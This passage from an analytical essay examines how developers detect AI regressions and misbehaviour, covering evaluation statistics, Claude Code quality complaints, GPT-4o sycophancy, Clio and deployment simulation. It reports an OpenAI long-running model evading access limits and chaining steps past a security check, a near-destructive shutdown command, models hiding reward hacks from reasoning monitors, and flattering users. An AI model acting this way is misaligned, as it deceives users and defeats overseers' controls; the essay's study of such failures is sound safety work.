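Some results will differ by chance, since Claude's answers are partly random. Suppose two runs of an unchanged version disagree on 8% of tasks, with each run passing 4% that the other fails. If a new version fails on a further 3%, the two versions disagree on 11% of tasks, and the number needed becomes

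n = 7.84 × (0.11 − 0.03²) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 950

The table applies the same assumptions to the misrouting.

| What the tester measures | Drop in pass rate | Different tasks, for each version | Same tasks for both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A change that affects everyone | 3 points | 2,900 | 950 |
| All traffic, with 0.8% of requests hit | 0.4 points | 158,000 | 41,000 |
| All traffic, with 16% of requests hit | 8 points | 440 | 190 |
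| Only the requests that went to the wrong servers | 50 points | 12 | 11 |

Testing the affected traffic separately reduces the number of tasks needed far more than pairing does. On the misconfigured servers, the pass rate would drop from 80% to 30%, and about a dozen tasks could be enough to detect that. The formula is rough for such small numbers, so 20 tasks would be safer.

Anthropic could test for faulty servers without knowing in advance which ones they are. If it divided its machines into 100 groups and tested each group, it could apply the Bonferroni correction to keep the overall false alarm rate at 5%. It would then need about 30 tasks per group, or 3,000 in all, plus a set of results from a server known to work.

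This works only if the tester groups the traffic by the property that the fault depends on. Grouping by server would have exposed the misrouting. It would have been less useful for finding the fault that dropped tokens, which depended on how many requests a chip was handling at once, and useless for finding the reasoning bug, which depended on how long a user had been away.

Asking for several answers to each task also reduces the effect of chance. In one of Miller's examples, an evaluation with 198 questions can reliably detect differences as small as 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that pairing the tasks and averaging over many answers lets testers detect differences several times smaller. Miller advises against making the model's output less random to steady the score, because that changes the behaviour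 the tester wants to measure. With sticky routing, repeated requests over one connection might all reach the same healthy server.

All these numbers are calculated as if tasks were independent, but results on questions about the same passage of text tend to be related. In one reading test that Miller analysed, allowing for this tripled the margin of error, so the test would need about nine times as many questions to be as precise as it had seemed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Messing that found typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small. Testers who rely on such figures will mistake some noise for real declines.

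### What complaints can show

One advantage users have over an evaluation is that they send far more requests. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day, 20% of them fail, and one failure in a thousand leads to a complaint. That produces about 200 complaints on a normal day, with chance variation of about 14 in either direction. A fault that lowers the pass rate by 0.4 points adds only four complaints a day, too few to notice against that variation, while an 8-point drop adds 80, which is well outside it.

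The 2025 episode followed this pattern. Anthropic couldn't distinguish the first complaints in early August from the usual variation. It opened an investigation only late in the month, when complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Real complaints vary more than those in the example, because people also complain after reading that others have. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, Willison found Anthropic's first public admission notable because complaints about declining quality often turn out to be unfounded.

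Complaints are also weak evidence about causes. The most detailed evidence from a user was an audit of 6,852 Claude Code sessions, which Stella Laurenzo published in 2026, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*. Claude wrote the audit's text from one user's logs, and the GitHub user benvanik (2026) posted it as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*. Claude read 6.6 files for each one it edited between 30 January and 12 February, but 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. The share of edits to files that Claude had not recently read rose from 6% to 34%, and the user interrupted it more than six times as often.

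These measures need no ground truth, and a company could calculate them without anyone reading a conversation. They are only proxies, since Claude may need to read fewer files when the task is easier. But a sudden change across thousands of users would be a good reason to investigate.

The audit was less reliable about the cause. It attributed the decline to Anthropic hiding Claude's written reasoning from users, which the company had done gradually during the week in March when quality seemed to collapse. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting on Hacker News as bcherny, replied that this affected only the display and did not reduce the reasoning. He pointed instead to the lower default effort and to a change on 9 February that let the model decide how long to reason.

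The February change fits part of the data better than anything in Anthropic's later account. Claude was already reading only 2.8 files per edit in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before the first of the three changes that the company blamed. But matching dates do not prove a cause, and the user had also moved from at most three simultaneous sessions to sometimes ten or more, on more projects. The audit's percentages imply about 1,200 edits in the good period and 15,000 in the bad one, so the audit may be comparing different kinds of work.

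One of its most striking figures is weak evidence. A program that caught Claude trying to stop work too early triggered 173 times after 8 March and never before. But the user wrote the program in response to this behaviour, so the earlier count of zero doesn't show that Claude had never behaved that way.

Other outside measurements differed on the size of the decline. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the security company TrustedSec measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. Another security company, Veracode, found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of test tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1. Veracode's figures compare two models, so they can't show whether Claude Code got worse in March. A tester would also need about 39,000 separate tasks per model to reliably detect a difference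 of one percentage point.

Anthropic says user reports made it possible to find and fix the 2026 problems. It had started investigating in early March, but its early replies made some customers feel that the company was blaming them. Many suspected that it was saving on computing power, which Anthropic denied. Relying on complaints works only for faults that annoy people. It failed to catch the flattery of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which many users rewarded with good ratings. Murphy and Underwood object that a company that depends on feedback leaves quality control to its customers. In automated work, there may be nobody watching to complain, and a user quoted by InfoQ said that a drop in quality can go unnoticed until several tasks later.

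### Would the 2025 remedies have worked in 2026?

After the server faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous evaluation on the servers that customers use, and better tools for investigating complaints without giving up users' privacy. It also added a check for unexpected characters in Claude's answers. Continuous evaluation of each type of server would probably have revealed the misrouting within days, but the changes that reduced quality in 2026 were not in the servers.

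The API, which other programs use to access Claude directly, worked normally throughout. Tests that send tasks straight to Anthropic's servers bypass Claude Code, so to detect the 2026 problems, the company would have had to run the public version of Claude Code with its default settings. That would have shown the effect of medium effort, which Anthropic already knew about and had accepted.

Even this test would have missed the reasoning bug if every task started in a new session. To trigger it, the tester would have had to begin a task, wait more than an hour, resume it and continue for several turns. A tester who thought of that sequence would have found the bug in a single run, without statistics, by checking directly which reasoning remained in the history.

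The length limit was the change a better evaluation was most likely to catch. Anthropic tested it for several weeks and saw no decline. During the later investigation, engineers used a wider set of evaluations and removed lines from the system prompt to measure each line's effect, a method called ablation. One of the evaluations showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic could have run the same tests before the release.

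Ablation can identify a cause, which neither complaints nor an average score can do. But it requires many comparisons. Testing 20 lines on ten evaluations takes 200, and at the 5% level about ten would show an effect by chance. Anthropic did not publish the number of tasks or a margin of error, although a drop in two models is harder to dismiss than a drop in one. Removing one line at a time can also miss combined effects. If two instructions each make Claude too brief, removing only one may change nothing.

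A sensitive evaluation needs testing too. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* recommends first comparing a model with itself, where any difference must be a false alarm. The model is then compared with a version that has a known change, which the test should detect. Anthropic said in 2025 that its new evaluations could better distinguish working software from broken software. That is the right standard, but a test that detects a misconfigured server may still miss that Claude has lost its earlier reasoning.

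Customers can also monitor a model from outside. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a program that repeatedly requests a single token from a model and checks whether the token probabilities have shifted. Over more than four months, it tracked 189 models and services from ten providers and found 37 suspected changes, nearly all in open-weight models. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that works on services that do not reveal probabilities and costs a thirtieth as much as alternatives. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) compares a service's current answers with its earlier ones and reports that nominally the same model could behave differently across providers.

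Such monitors are good at detecting changes, but not every change is a decline. They can also miss a fault that affects few requests. With one request an hour and 0.8% of traffic misrouted, a monitor would reach a faulty server about once every five days, and a single odd result would look like noise. In March 2026, Claude Code got worse while the API stayed the same, so a monitor on the API would have detected no change.

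Anthropic's new promises in April 2026 addressed the causes more directly. More employees would use the public version of Claude Code. Anthropic would run a broad set of evaluations for each model on every change to the system prompt, continue its ablations, and give its code review tool access to more of the surrounding software. When Anthropic later tried the tool on the faulty change, Opus 4.7 found the reasoning bug and Opus 4.6 did not. That is encouraging, but Opus 4.7 came out three weeks after the bug, and one success on a change already known to be faulty doesn't show how many false alarms the tool would raise in daily use.

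Anthropic also promised staged rollouts for any change that might make Claude less capable, releasing it to a small share of users first. If Anthropic chose those users at random, it could compare them with everyone else over the same days, so a busy week or a change in the kind of work people do would affect both groups equally. It has enough users to detect small differences, but it has no record of whether each user's task succeeded, so it would have to compare proxies such as interruptions, repeated requests and complaints.

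Murphy and Underwood point out two further problems with staged rollouts of models. The behaviour of a model depends on what users do, so a trial may have to last a long time, and several models running at once can affect each other and leave no stable baseline. A short trial could miss a bug like the one that erased reasoning, which appeared only after a user had left a session and come back. A rollout also helps only if somebody recognises that a change might affect quality, and the traffic change of 29 August 2025 looked like routine maintenance.

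In July 2026, Anthropic changed how Claude Code handles its questions to users, because unanswered questions were holding up long jobs. Some users had relied on those questions as a chance to stop Claude before it did something they didn't want. Thariq, the engineer responsible, wrote on Hacker News that internal feedback had been good, but that the change should have been optional and included in the public changelog. Because it wasn't in the changelog, users who noticed Claude behaving differently couldn't easily connect this with the update.

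## GPT-4o and a long-running model: failures that OpenAI's tests did not contain

Larger or better-aimed versions of Anthropic's existing tests could have caught several of Claude's faults. OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, has described two failures where its tests did not measure what went wrong. In April 2025 it released a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users, and its release process did not track flattery. In 2026 a model built to work alone for long periods got around limits where earlier models had stopped.

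### The update of April 2025

OpenAI released the GPT-4o update over 24 and 25 April, aiming to give the model a more intuitive personality. But the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Researchers call this tendency to please users at the expense of honesty "sycophancy". About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and many had started to ask it for deeply personal advice.

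By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and other early signals that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI traced the problem to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the training software makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used its memory of a person's earlier conversations, and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes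 the mistake as focusing too much on short-term feedback. Neither account estimates how much each change contributed.

### Why the release went ahead

Before the release, OpenAI ran the model on stored sets of tasks covering mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their ratings and habits with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like the new version. OpenAI had safety tests that could block a launch, but they mostly concerned harm by malicious users. Some of its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

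OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that OpenAI had deployed a model whose goals differed so clearly from the ones the company wanted.

The only warning came from expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model before launch. Some said the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of a few subjective impressions. It launched the update, citing positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

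The decision is easier to criticise in hindsight, and OpenAI has not published how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. But the user test was weaker evidence than it appeared, because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings and then used those ratings to judge the result. Anthropic's evaluations had a different problem, which was that they were too noisy to show a small loss of quality. A larger A/B test of GPT-4o would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. The testers were few and their doubts were vague, but they did not judge the model by the ratings it was trained to earn.

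OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early, and added sycophancy evaluations to its release process. When GPT-5 came out later in 2025, OpenAI listed "minimizing sycophancy" among its advances.

### How approval can rise while quality falls

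User approval is often a reasonable proxy for the quality of an answer, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. It is misleading when people like an answer for reasons that have little to do with its quality. In two experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than other answers, although the sycophantic ones made their judgement worse.

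Suppose someone with a weak business plan asks whether to quit their job, and a developer scores two possible answers from 0 to 1 on both usefulness and user approval.

| Answer | Usefulness | Approval | Reward if approval counts for 20% | Reward if approval counts for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

The flattering answer gets the higher reward once approval has more than a third of the weight in the reward. A developer who adds an approval signal for good reasons can exceed that weight without noticing, and average approval will then rise while usefulness falls.

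Training can also turn a slight preference into a strong habit. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses a standard form of training from human preferences, in which a number β sets how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. In a simple case with only two kinds of answer, the effect on the odds of a flattering one is

odds after training = odds before × e^(β × reward advantage)

If people choose the flattering answer over the frank one 55% of the time, the usual method of learning rewards from such choices gives the flattering answer a reward advantage of ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45), or about 0.2. A model that flattered in 10% of its answers before training would flatter in about 45% after training with β = 10, and in about 86% with β = 20.

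How strongly people prefer agreement depends on who they are and what they are judging. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three datasets in which people chose between answers. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the answer they prefer, the winning answer was the more agreeable one in 28% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 20%, with no difference in the rest. That gap of about 9 points compares with 11 points in an Anthropic dataset and under 2 in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. The preference was often strongest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues doubt the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter.

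Their more detailed results are less reassuring about thumbs-up data. When a user made an unjustified moral or personal claim, Chatbot Arena's voters still favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. ChatGPT's users probably resemble the Chatbot Arena voters more, because they rate answers to their own questions.

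### Measuring flattery in 2026

The easiest tests of flattery use questions with known answers. After the model answers correctly, the tester objects and checks whether it switches to a wrong answer, a switch that *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) calls regressive sycophancy. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment by Laban and colleagues in which asking "are you sure?" changed 46% of answers on average, across ten models and seven tasks. A model could pass this test and still praise a terrible business plan. ELEPHANT, a newer test that *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) describes, covers more of what went wrong with GPT-4o. It checks whether a model validates the user's feelings and point of view, avoids giving clear guidance, or accepts the user's framing of a problem without question.

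But a test that counts all agreement as a failure will penalise a model for confirming a true statement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues have a language model judge each claim the user makes and place the answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. Agreement counts as a failure only if the claim needed correction or qualification. This automated judge matched the majority human label on 92% of 299 examples and experts' labels on 93% of another 99.

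They used it to score 14 models on 3,298 messages written to invite flattery. Putting a profile of the user just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. In 2025 OpenAI had seen memory make flattery worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. The result suggests that testing a model in a blank conversation will understate how much it flatters people it has information about.

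Some automated judges are less accurate. The one in *PersistBench* (2026), a set of tests for models with long-term memory, had a sensitivity of 81% and a positive predictive value of 83% on 50 examples. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged 5 of the 19 acceptable answers. If 9% of real conversations involved flattery, a judge with these error rates would flag about 31% of all conversations, and more than three-quarters of its flags would be false.

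Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of real conversations in which people asked it for personal guidance. An automatic classifier assessed whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. The rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic then wrote training examples based on the situations in which Claude flattered people most. In relationship guidance, Opus 4.7 had half the rate of Opus 4.6. The comparison between models is probably more reliable than the rates themselves, because a classifier that is too strict or too lenient will tend to misjudge both models in the same way.

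A developer can build tests like these once it knows that flattery is a problem, but they would not have helped with the failures OpenAI encountered in 2026.

### A model that kept trying

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. The company had designed this general-purpose model to work without supervision for very long periods, and a limited number of employees were using it under monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that during this use the model often kept looking for a way past restrictions on what it could access, whereas earlier models had given up and returned to the user.

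In one case, OpenAI had the model work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a significant improvement. Its instructions were to post the result only on the company's internal messaging system, but the contest's rules were to submit results publicly. The model followed the contest's rules, and after about an hour it had got around the limits on outside access and published its work. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and several later records built on the method.

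In another case, a user asked the model to solve a problem, and it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions. A security check stopped its first attempt, and the model then took a series of steps to get past the check. Many safety controls examine one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and asking the user about sensitive ones. They are weak against a sequence of actions that each look acceptable but lead to an alarming outcome.

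OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new evaluations. It found that its models became worse at retaining instructions during long runs, and it trained the new model to retain them better. It also built a monitor that reviews the whole session and can pause it so the user can decide whether to continue.

To test these safeguards, engineers recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The monitor caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be of low severity. In one of those, the model issued a command that would have shut down every program it had permission to stop on that machine. The command failed only because it timed out, so one could reasonably call the action serious despite the lucky result. OpenAI published no detection rate or false alarm rate. The model's behaviour varies between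 runs, so the recreated sessions did not always go wrong in the same way.

OpenAI restored limited access and several weeks later had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards. The pause worked far better than the response to GPT-4o in one respect, because the failures were discovered among a limited group of employees rather than hundreds of millions of customers.

### Why a clean short test says little about a long run

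A small fault rate adds up over a long task. If a model has a 0.1% chance of a fault at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one fault in n steps is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

| Steps in the task | Chance of at least one fault |
|---|---|
| 20 | 2% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

A model that completes 98% of short tests without a fault could therefore go wrong in most of its long tasks.

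However, this arithmetic alone doesn't explain why OpenAI's evaluations missed the new failures. A hundred 20-step tests contain 2,000 steps, and at a fault rate of 0.1% per step they have an 86% chance of showing at least one fault. Short tests cannot catch a fault that occurs only late in a task, such as after the model has lost track of an instruction or met the same obstacle many times. If the fault rate is zero for the first 200 steps and 0.1% per step after that, a 1,000-step task has a 55% chance of a fault, but 20-step tests will never show one, however many are run.

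A model can pass every test and still have a fairly high failure rate. If it fails 1% of the time, the chance that it passes 300 independent tests in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A tester who sees no failures in 300 tests can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. On a service that handles a million requests a day, a 1% rate would mean 10,000 failures daily. More generally, after n tests without a failure, the upper limit on the rate at 95% confidence is roughly 3 ÷ n, which is called the rule of three. To show that failures are rarer than one in 100,000, the tester needs about 300,000 tests without a failure.

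The two calculations can be combined. If 300 tests of 20 steps each show no fault, that makes 6,000 clean steps, but the fault rate per step could still be as high as 3 ÷ 6,000, or 0.05%. At that rate, a 1,000-step task has a 39% chance of at least one fault. This assumes that later steps are no riskier than early ones, which the long-running model gives reason to doubt. The rule also applies to OpenAI's several weeks without a serious incident. How reassuring those weeks are depends on how many long sessions the model ran, which OpenAI has not disclosed.

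The rule of three applies only to failures that a tester would recognise. For example, GPT-4o could have given flattering answers throughout OpenAI's evaluations without lowering its mathematics score.

### Sorting conversations to find problems nobody listed

One way to find failures that tests don't cover is to start from how people use a model. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool of the same name that Anthropic built for this. The tool is meant to show analysts the patterns in millions of conversations without anyone reading them.

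Clio first has a language model answer a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done, and leave out private details. A second program converts each answer into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and sorts the answers into groups. Clio discards groups with too few users or conversations. A language model then writes a title and summary for each remaining group, and another removes any that still contain private information. Analysts see a map of the groups and can look for ones they did not expect. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

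Clio can reveal misuse that no single conversation would show. It found a large group of conversations in which many different accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was harmless, but the accounts belonged to a coordinated operation, and Anthropic removed them. Clio also exposed errors in Anthropic's automatic safety filters, which had wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. Clio's average concern rating for each group of conversations had a correlation of 0.71 with how often the filters flagged that group, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

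Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's accuracy on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. Clio identified the right topic category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (August 2026) warns researchers not to cite this figure for judgements about how the model behaved or how the user felt, because the original study did not test those.

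Such judgements tend to be exaggerated. If a researcher asks what Claude did wrong in each conversation, Claude will name something, however minor, even where it behaved well. The group descriptions can be more exaggerated still, so that ordinary agreement with a user becomes "uncritical sycophancy". Two runs on the same data also produce different groups. Anthropic therefore advises against using the groups to measure how common a problem is, and recommends using a classifier with fixed categories instead.

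Anthropic (2026) had by then renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and let teams from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR use it, each on about 250,000 conversations. Their results depended heavily on how they worded their questions, and mistakes were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. The teams first tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked there gave misleading categories on conversations with Claude. Anthropic withheld one set of Oxford's results because it suspected that a question was badly phrased.

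The privacy protections can also fail. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026, *CLIOPATRA*) attacked a local copy of Clio containing artificial medical chats and recovered private details in up to 65% of cases. A team at Imperial College London audited the data from the 2026 studies and could not identify any users, but it worked only from the published results and did not try this kind of attack.

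Clio would probably have been of some use against GPT-4o's flattery because the flattery was widespread, but only if an analyst had asked about the model's behaviour. Grouping conversations by topic would have produced a group of people seeking career advice, without showing that the advice had become worse. Clio would have been much less use against the long-running model. Tamkin and colleagues say that it finds only patterns shared by many conversations, so it may miss a single extreme event, and that it can never prove a behaviour is absent.

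### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Sorting conversations finds problems after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes deployment simulation, a method OpenAI developed to look for them beforehand using real conversations. Engineers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details, and cut each conversation off after a message from the user. The unreleased model writes the next answer. Automated graders then count known kinds of misbehaviour, while a separate search looks for new ones. After the release, the engineers repeat the count on real traffic to see how accurate the forecast was.

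The test covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual test, which collects prompts that caused trouble in the past, covers only forbidden content, such as some sexual material. For those categories, the usual test predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time and the simulation did so 92% of the time. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the simulation's typical error was a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000 messages, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15.

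Simply forecasting that rates would not change worked about as well overall as the simulation. For GPT-5.4, the one release where the engineers fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes, the simulation was closer for only 11 of the 20 categories, and its average score was no better. Many rates had hardly moved, which favours a forecast of no change. The simulation was closer for eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed substantially. A developer most needs to know about categories that change substantially, but can't tell in advance which they will be.

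The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases in 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real software, which engineers can reduce. Calculator hacking is also the method's best success. It first appeared with GPT-5.1 and was on no existing list of failures. When the engineers later simulated that release, their automatic search found it, but this is a single discovery, made after the fact, of a fairly common behaviour.

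Tests that use real conversations are also harder for a model to recognise. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of records from conventional evaluations. This partly addresses Rost's worry that models behave differently when they can tell they are being tested.

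OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Developers still need testers who deliberately try to provoke the worst failures, which a random sample will seldom contain. The graders are another weak point, because they rely on the model's written reasoning for some kinds of misbehaviour.

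GPT-4o's flattery was common enough for a simulation to detect, provided that a grader checked for it or the search for new problems flagged it. Outsiders could have tried something similar. When Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with 100,000 public WildChat conversations instead of OpenAI's private data, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The forecasts still correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 64% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

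Long tasks are harder to replay because the model edits files and uses other programs, and something has to respond to those actions. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, so Williams and colleagues had a second language model imitate the responses, using 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' coding sessions. At first, a third model that compared real and imitated sessions mistook the imitation for the real one only 12% of the time. After the engineers gave the imitator the original session, a copy of the code and examples of past responses, this rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing.

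The original session helps less when the new model takes a different path from the old one. Williams and colleagues caution that their results do not show the method can handle a sudden jump in capability. The long-running model made such a jump, and its predecessors' recorded sessions would have ended at the obstacles where those models gave up.

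## Reading a model's written reasoning and internal activity

Developers often look for misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer. In October 2026 Google described a training run in which this text began to look cleaner while the model's behaviour got worse. Dragan and Popa (2026) explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the written reasoning.

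A reward hack is a shortcut that earns a high score in training without doing the task properly. For example, a model asked to write a sorting program might write one that only returns the answers the tests expect. During Google's training run, words associated with reward hacks became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of reward hacks in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of reward hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes these figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

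Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start, and the number then rose by the same 26% as the signs of them.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 112 | 459 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,260 |

Unmentioned shortcuts would have quadrupled, while mentioned ones would have fallen by only 10%. The model was therefore probably also writing less about the shortcuts it still mentioned. An engineer who tracked only the model's written reasoning would have concluded that shortcut use had fallen by more than half, when it had grown by about a quarter.

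A model can avoid a penalty on its reasoning by not taking shortcuts or by not writing about them, and training reinforces either. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline in the penalized run. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so the percentages may not apply to Gemini. But OpenAI had already found in *CoT Monitoring* (2025) that models under strong pressure of this kind learn to hide their intentions. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several ways developers can lose this source of information, including accidental leaks of reasoning into grading.

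### Does the reasoning report what drove the answer?

Even without such a penalty, written reasoning can leave out what determined an answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. It did in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average, so brevity alone doesn't explain the omissions.

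The experiment works because the researchers added the hint themselves and so know what changed the answer. In live use, nobody has a record of what influenced an answer. A model can also follow a hint without writing anything down, whereas it may need to write out the steps of a long calculation. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) therefore separates the question of why a model gave an answer from the question of what steps it took. Written reasoning that reliably shows which theorem a model used may not show that a user's opinion swayed it.

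Newer tests cover both questions. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) uses six, in which a second model reads the reasoning but not the final answer. In some, the second model must detect an outside influence, such as a planted hint, an instruction to answer wrongly, or stored information about the user that could affect advice. In others, it must identify which theorems the first model applied, or predict whether that model will claim to have finished a task when information was missing.

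OpenAI developed these tests for *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), which scores the results with a simple product:

monitorability = share of real cases flagged × share of other cases left alone

If the second model flags 90% of the answers that a hint influenced and leaves 80% of the rest unflagged, the score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Flagging everything scores zero, and flagging at random half the time scores 0.25. OpenAI found that models were generally but not perfectly monitorable, and that longer reasoning was usually more informative. This is compatible with Anthropic's result, because giving a model more room to reason may make its reasoning more informative even if its longest answers to a given set of questions are the ones that don't mention the hint.

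### Models that need to write less

The case for reading a model's reasoning depends partly on models needing to write it out to solve hard problems. Researchers from several AI companies and institutes warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that the opportunity to monitor models this way might not last. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, examines two proxies for monitorability. One is how well a model solves problems without writing out its reasoning, and the other is how well it can control what the reasoning contains when told to.

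Models are becoming able to do more without written reasoning, and they are gaining control over the reasoning they write. Wang and colleagues found that models which predict text better before further training also do more without written reasoning. Some changes to a model's internal design also increase what it can do this way. Reinforcement learning, and training on text that other models wrote, can increase a model's control over its reasoning. OpenAI had been more optimistic in March 2026, because the models it tested had little control over their reasoning and further training reduced it.

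The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measured how fast the first proxy is changing. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student competitor about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about six minutes for earlier models. These times measure how hard the problems are, not how long the model took. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested a wider range of tasks and put the figure at probably 15 to 40 minutes, though it could be anywhere from eight minutes to an hour because Astra solved nearly all the tasks. The same team had earlier forecast that models could pass seven minutes by 2028.

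AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when explicitly told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The result doesn't show how often models leave content out in ordinary use, without such instructions.

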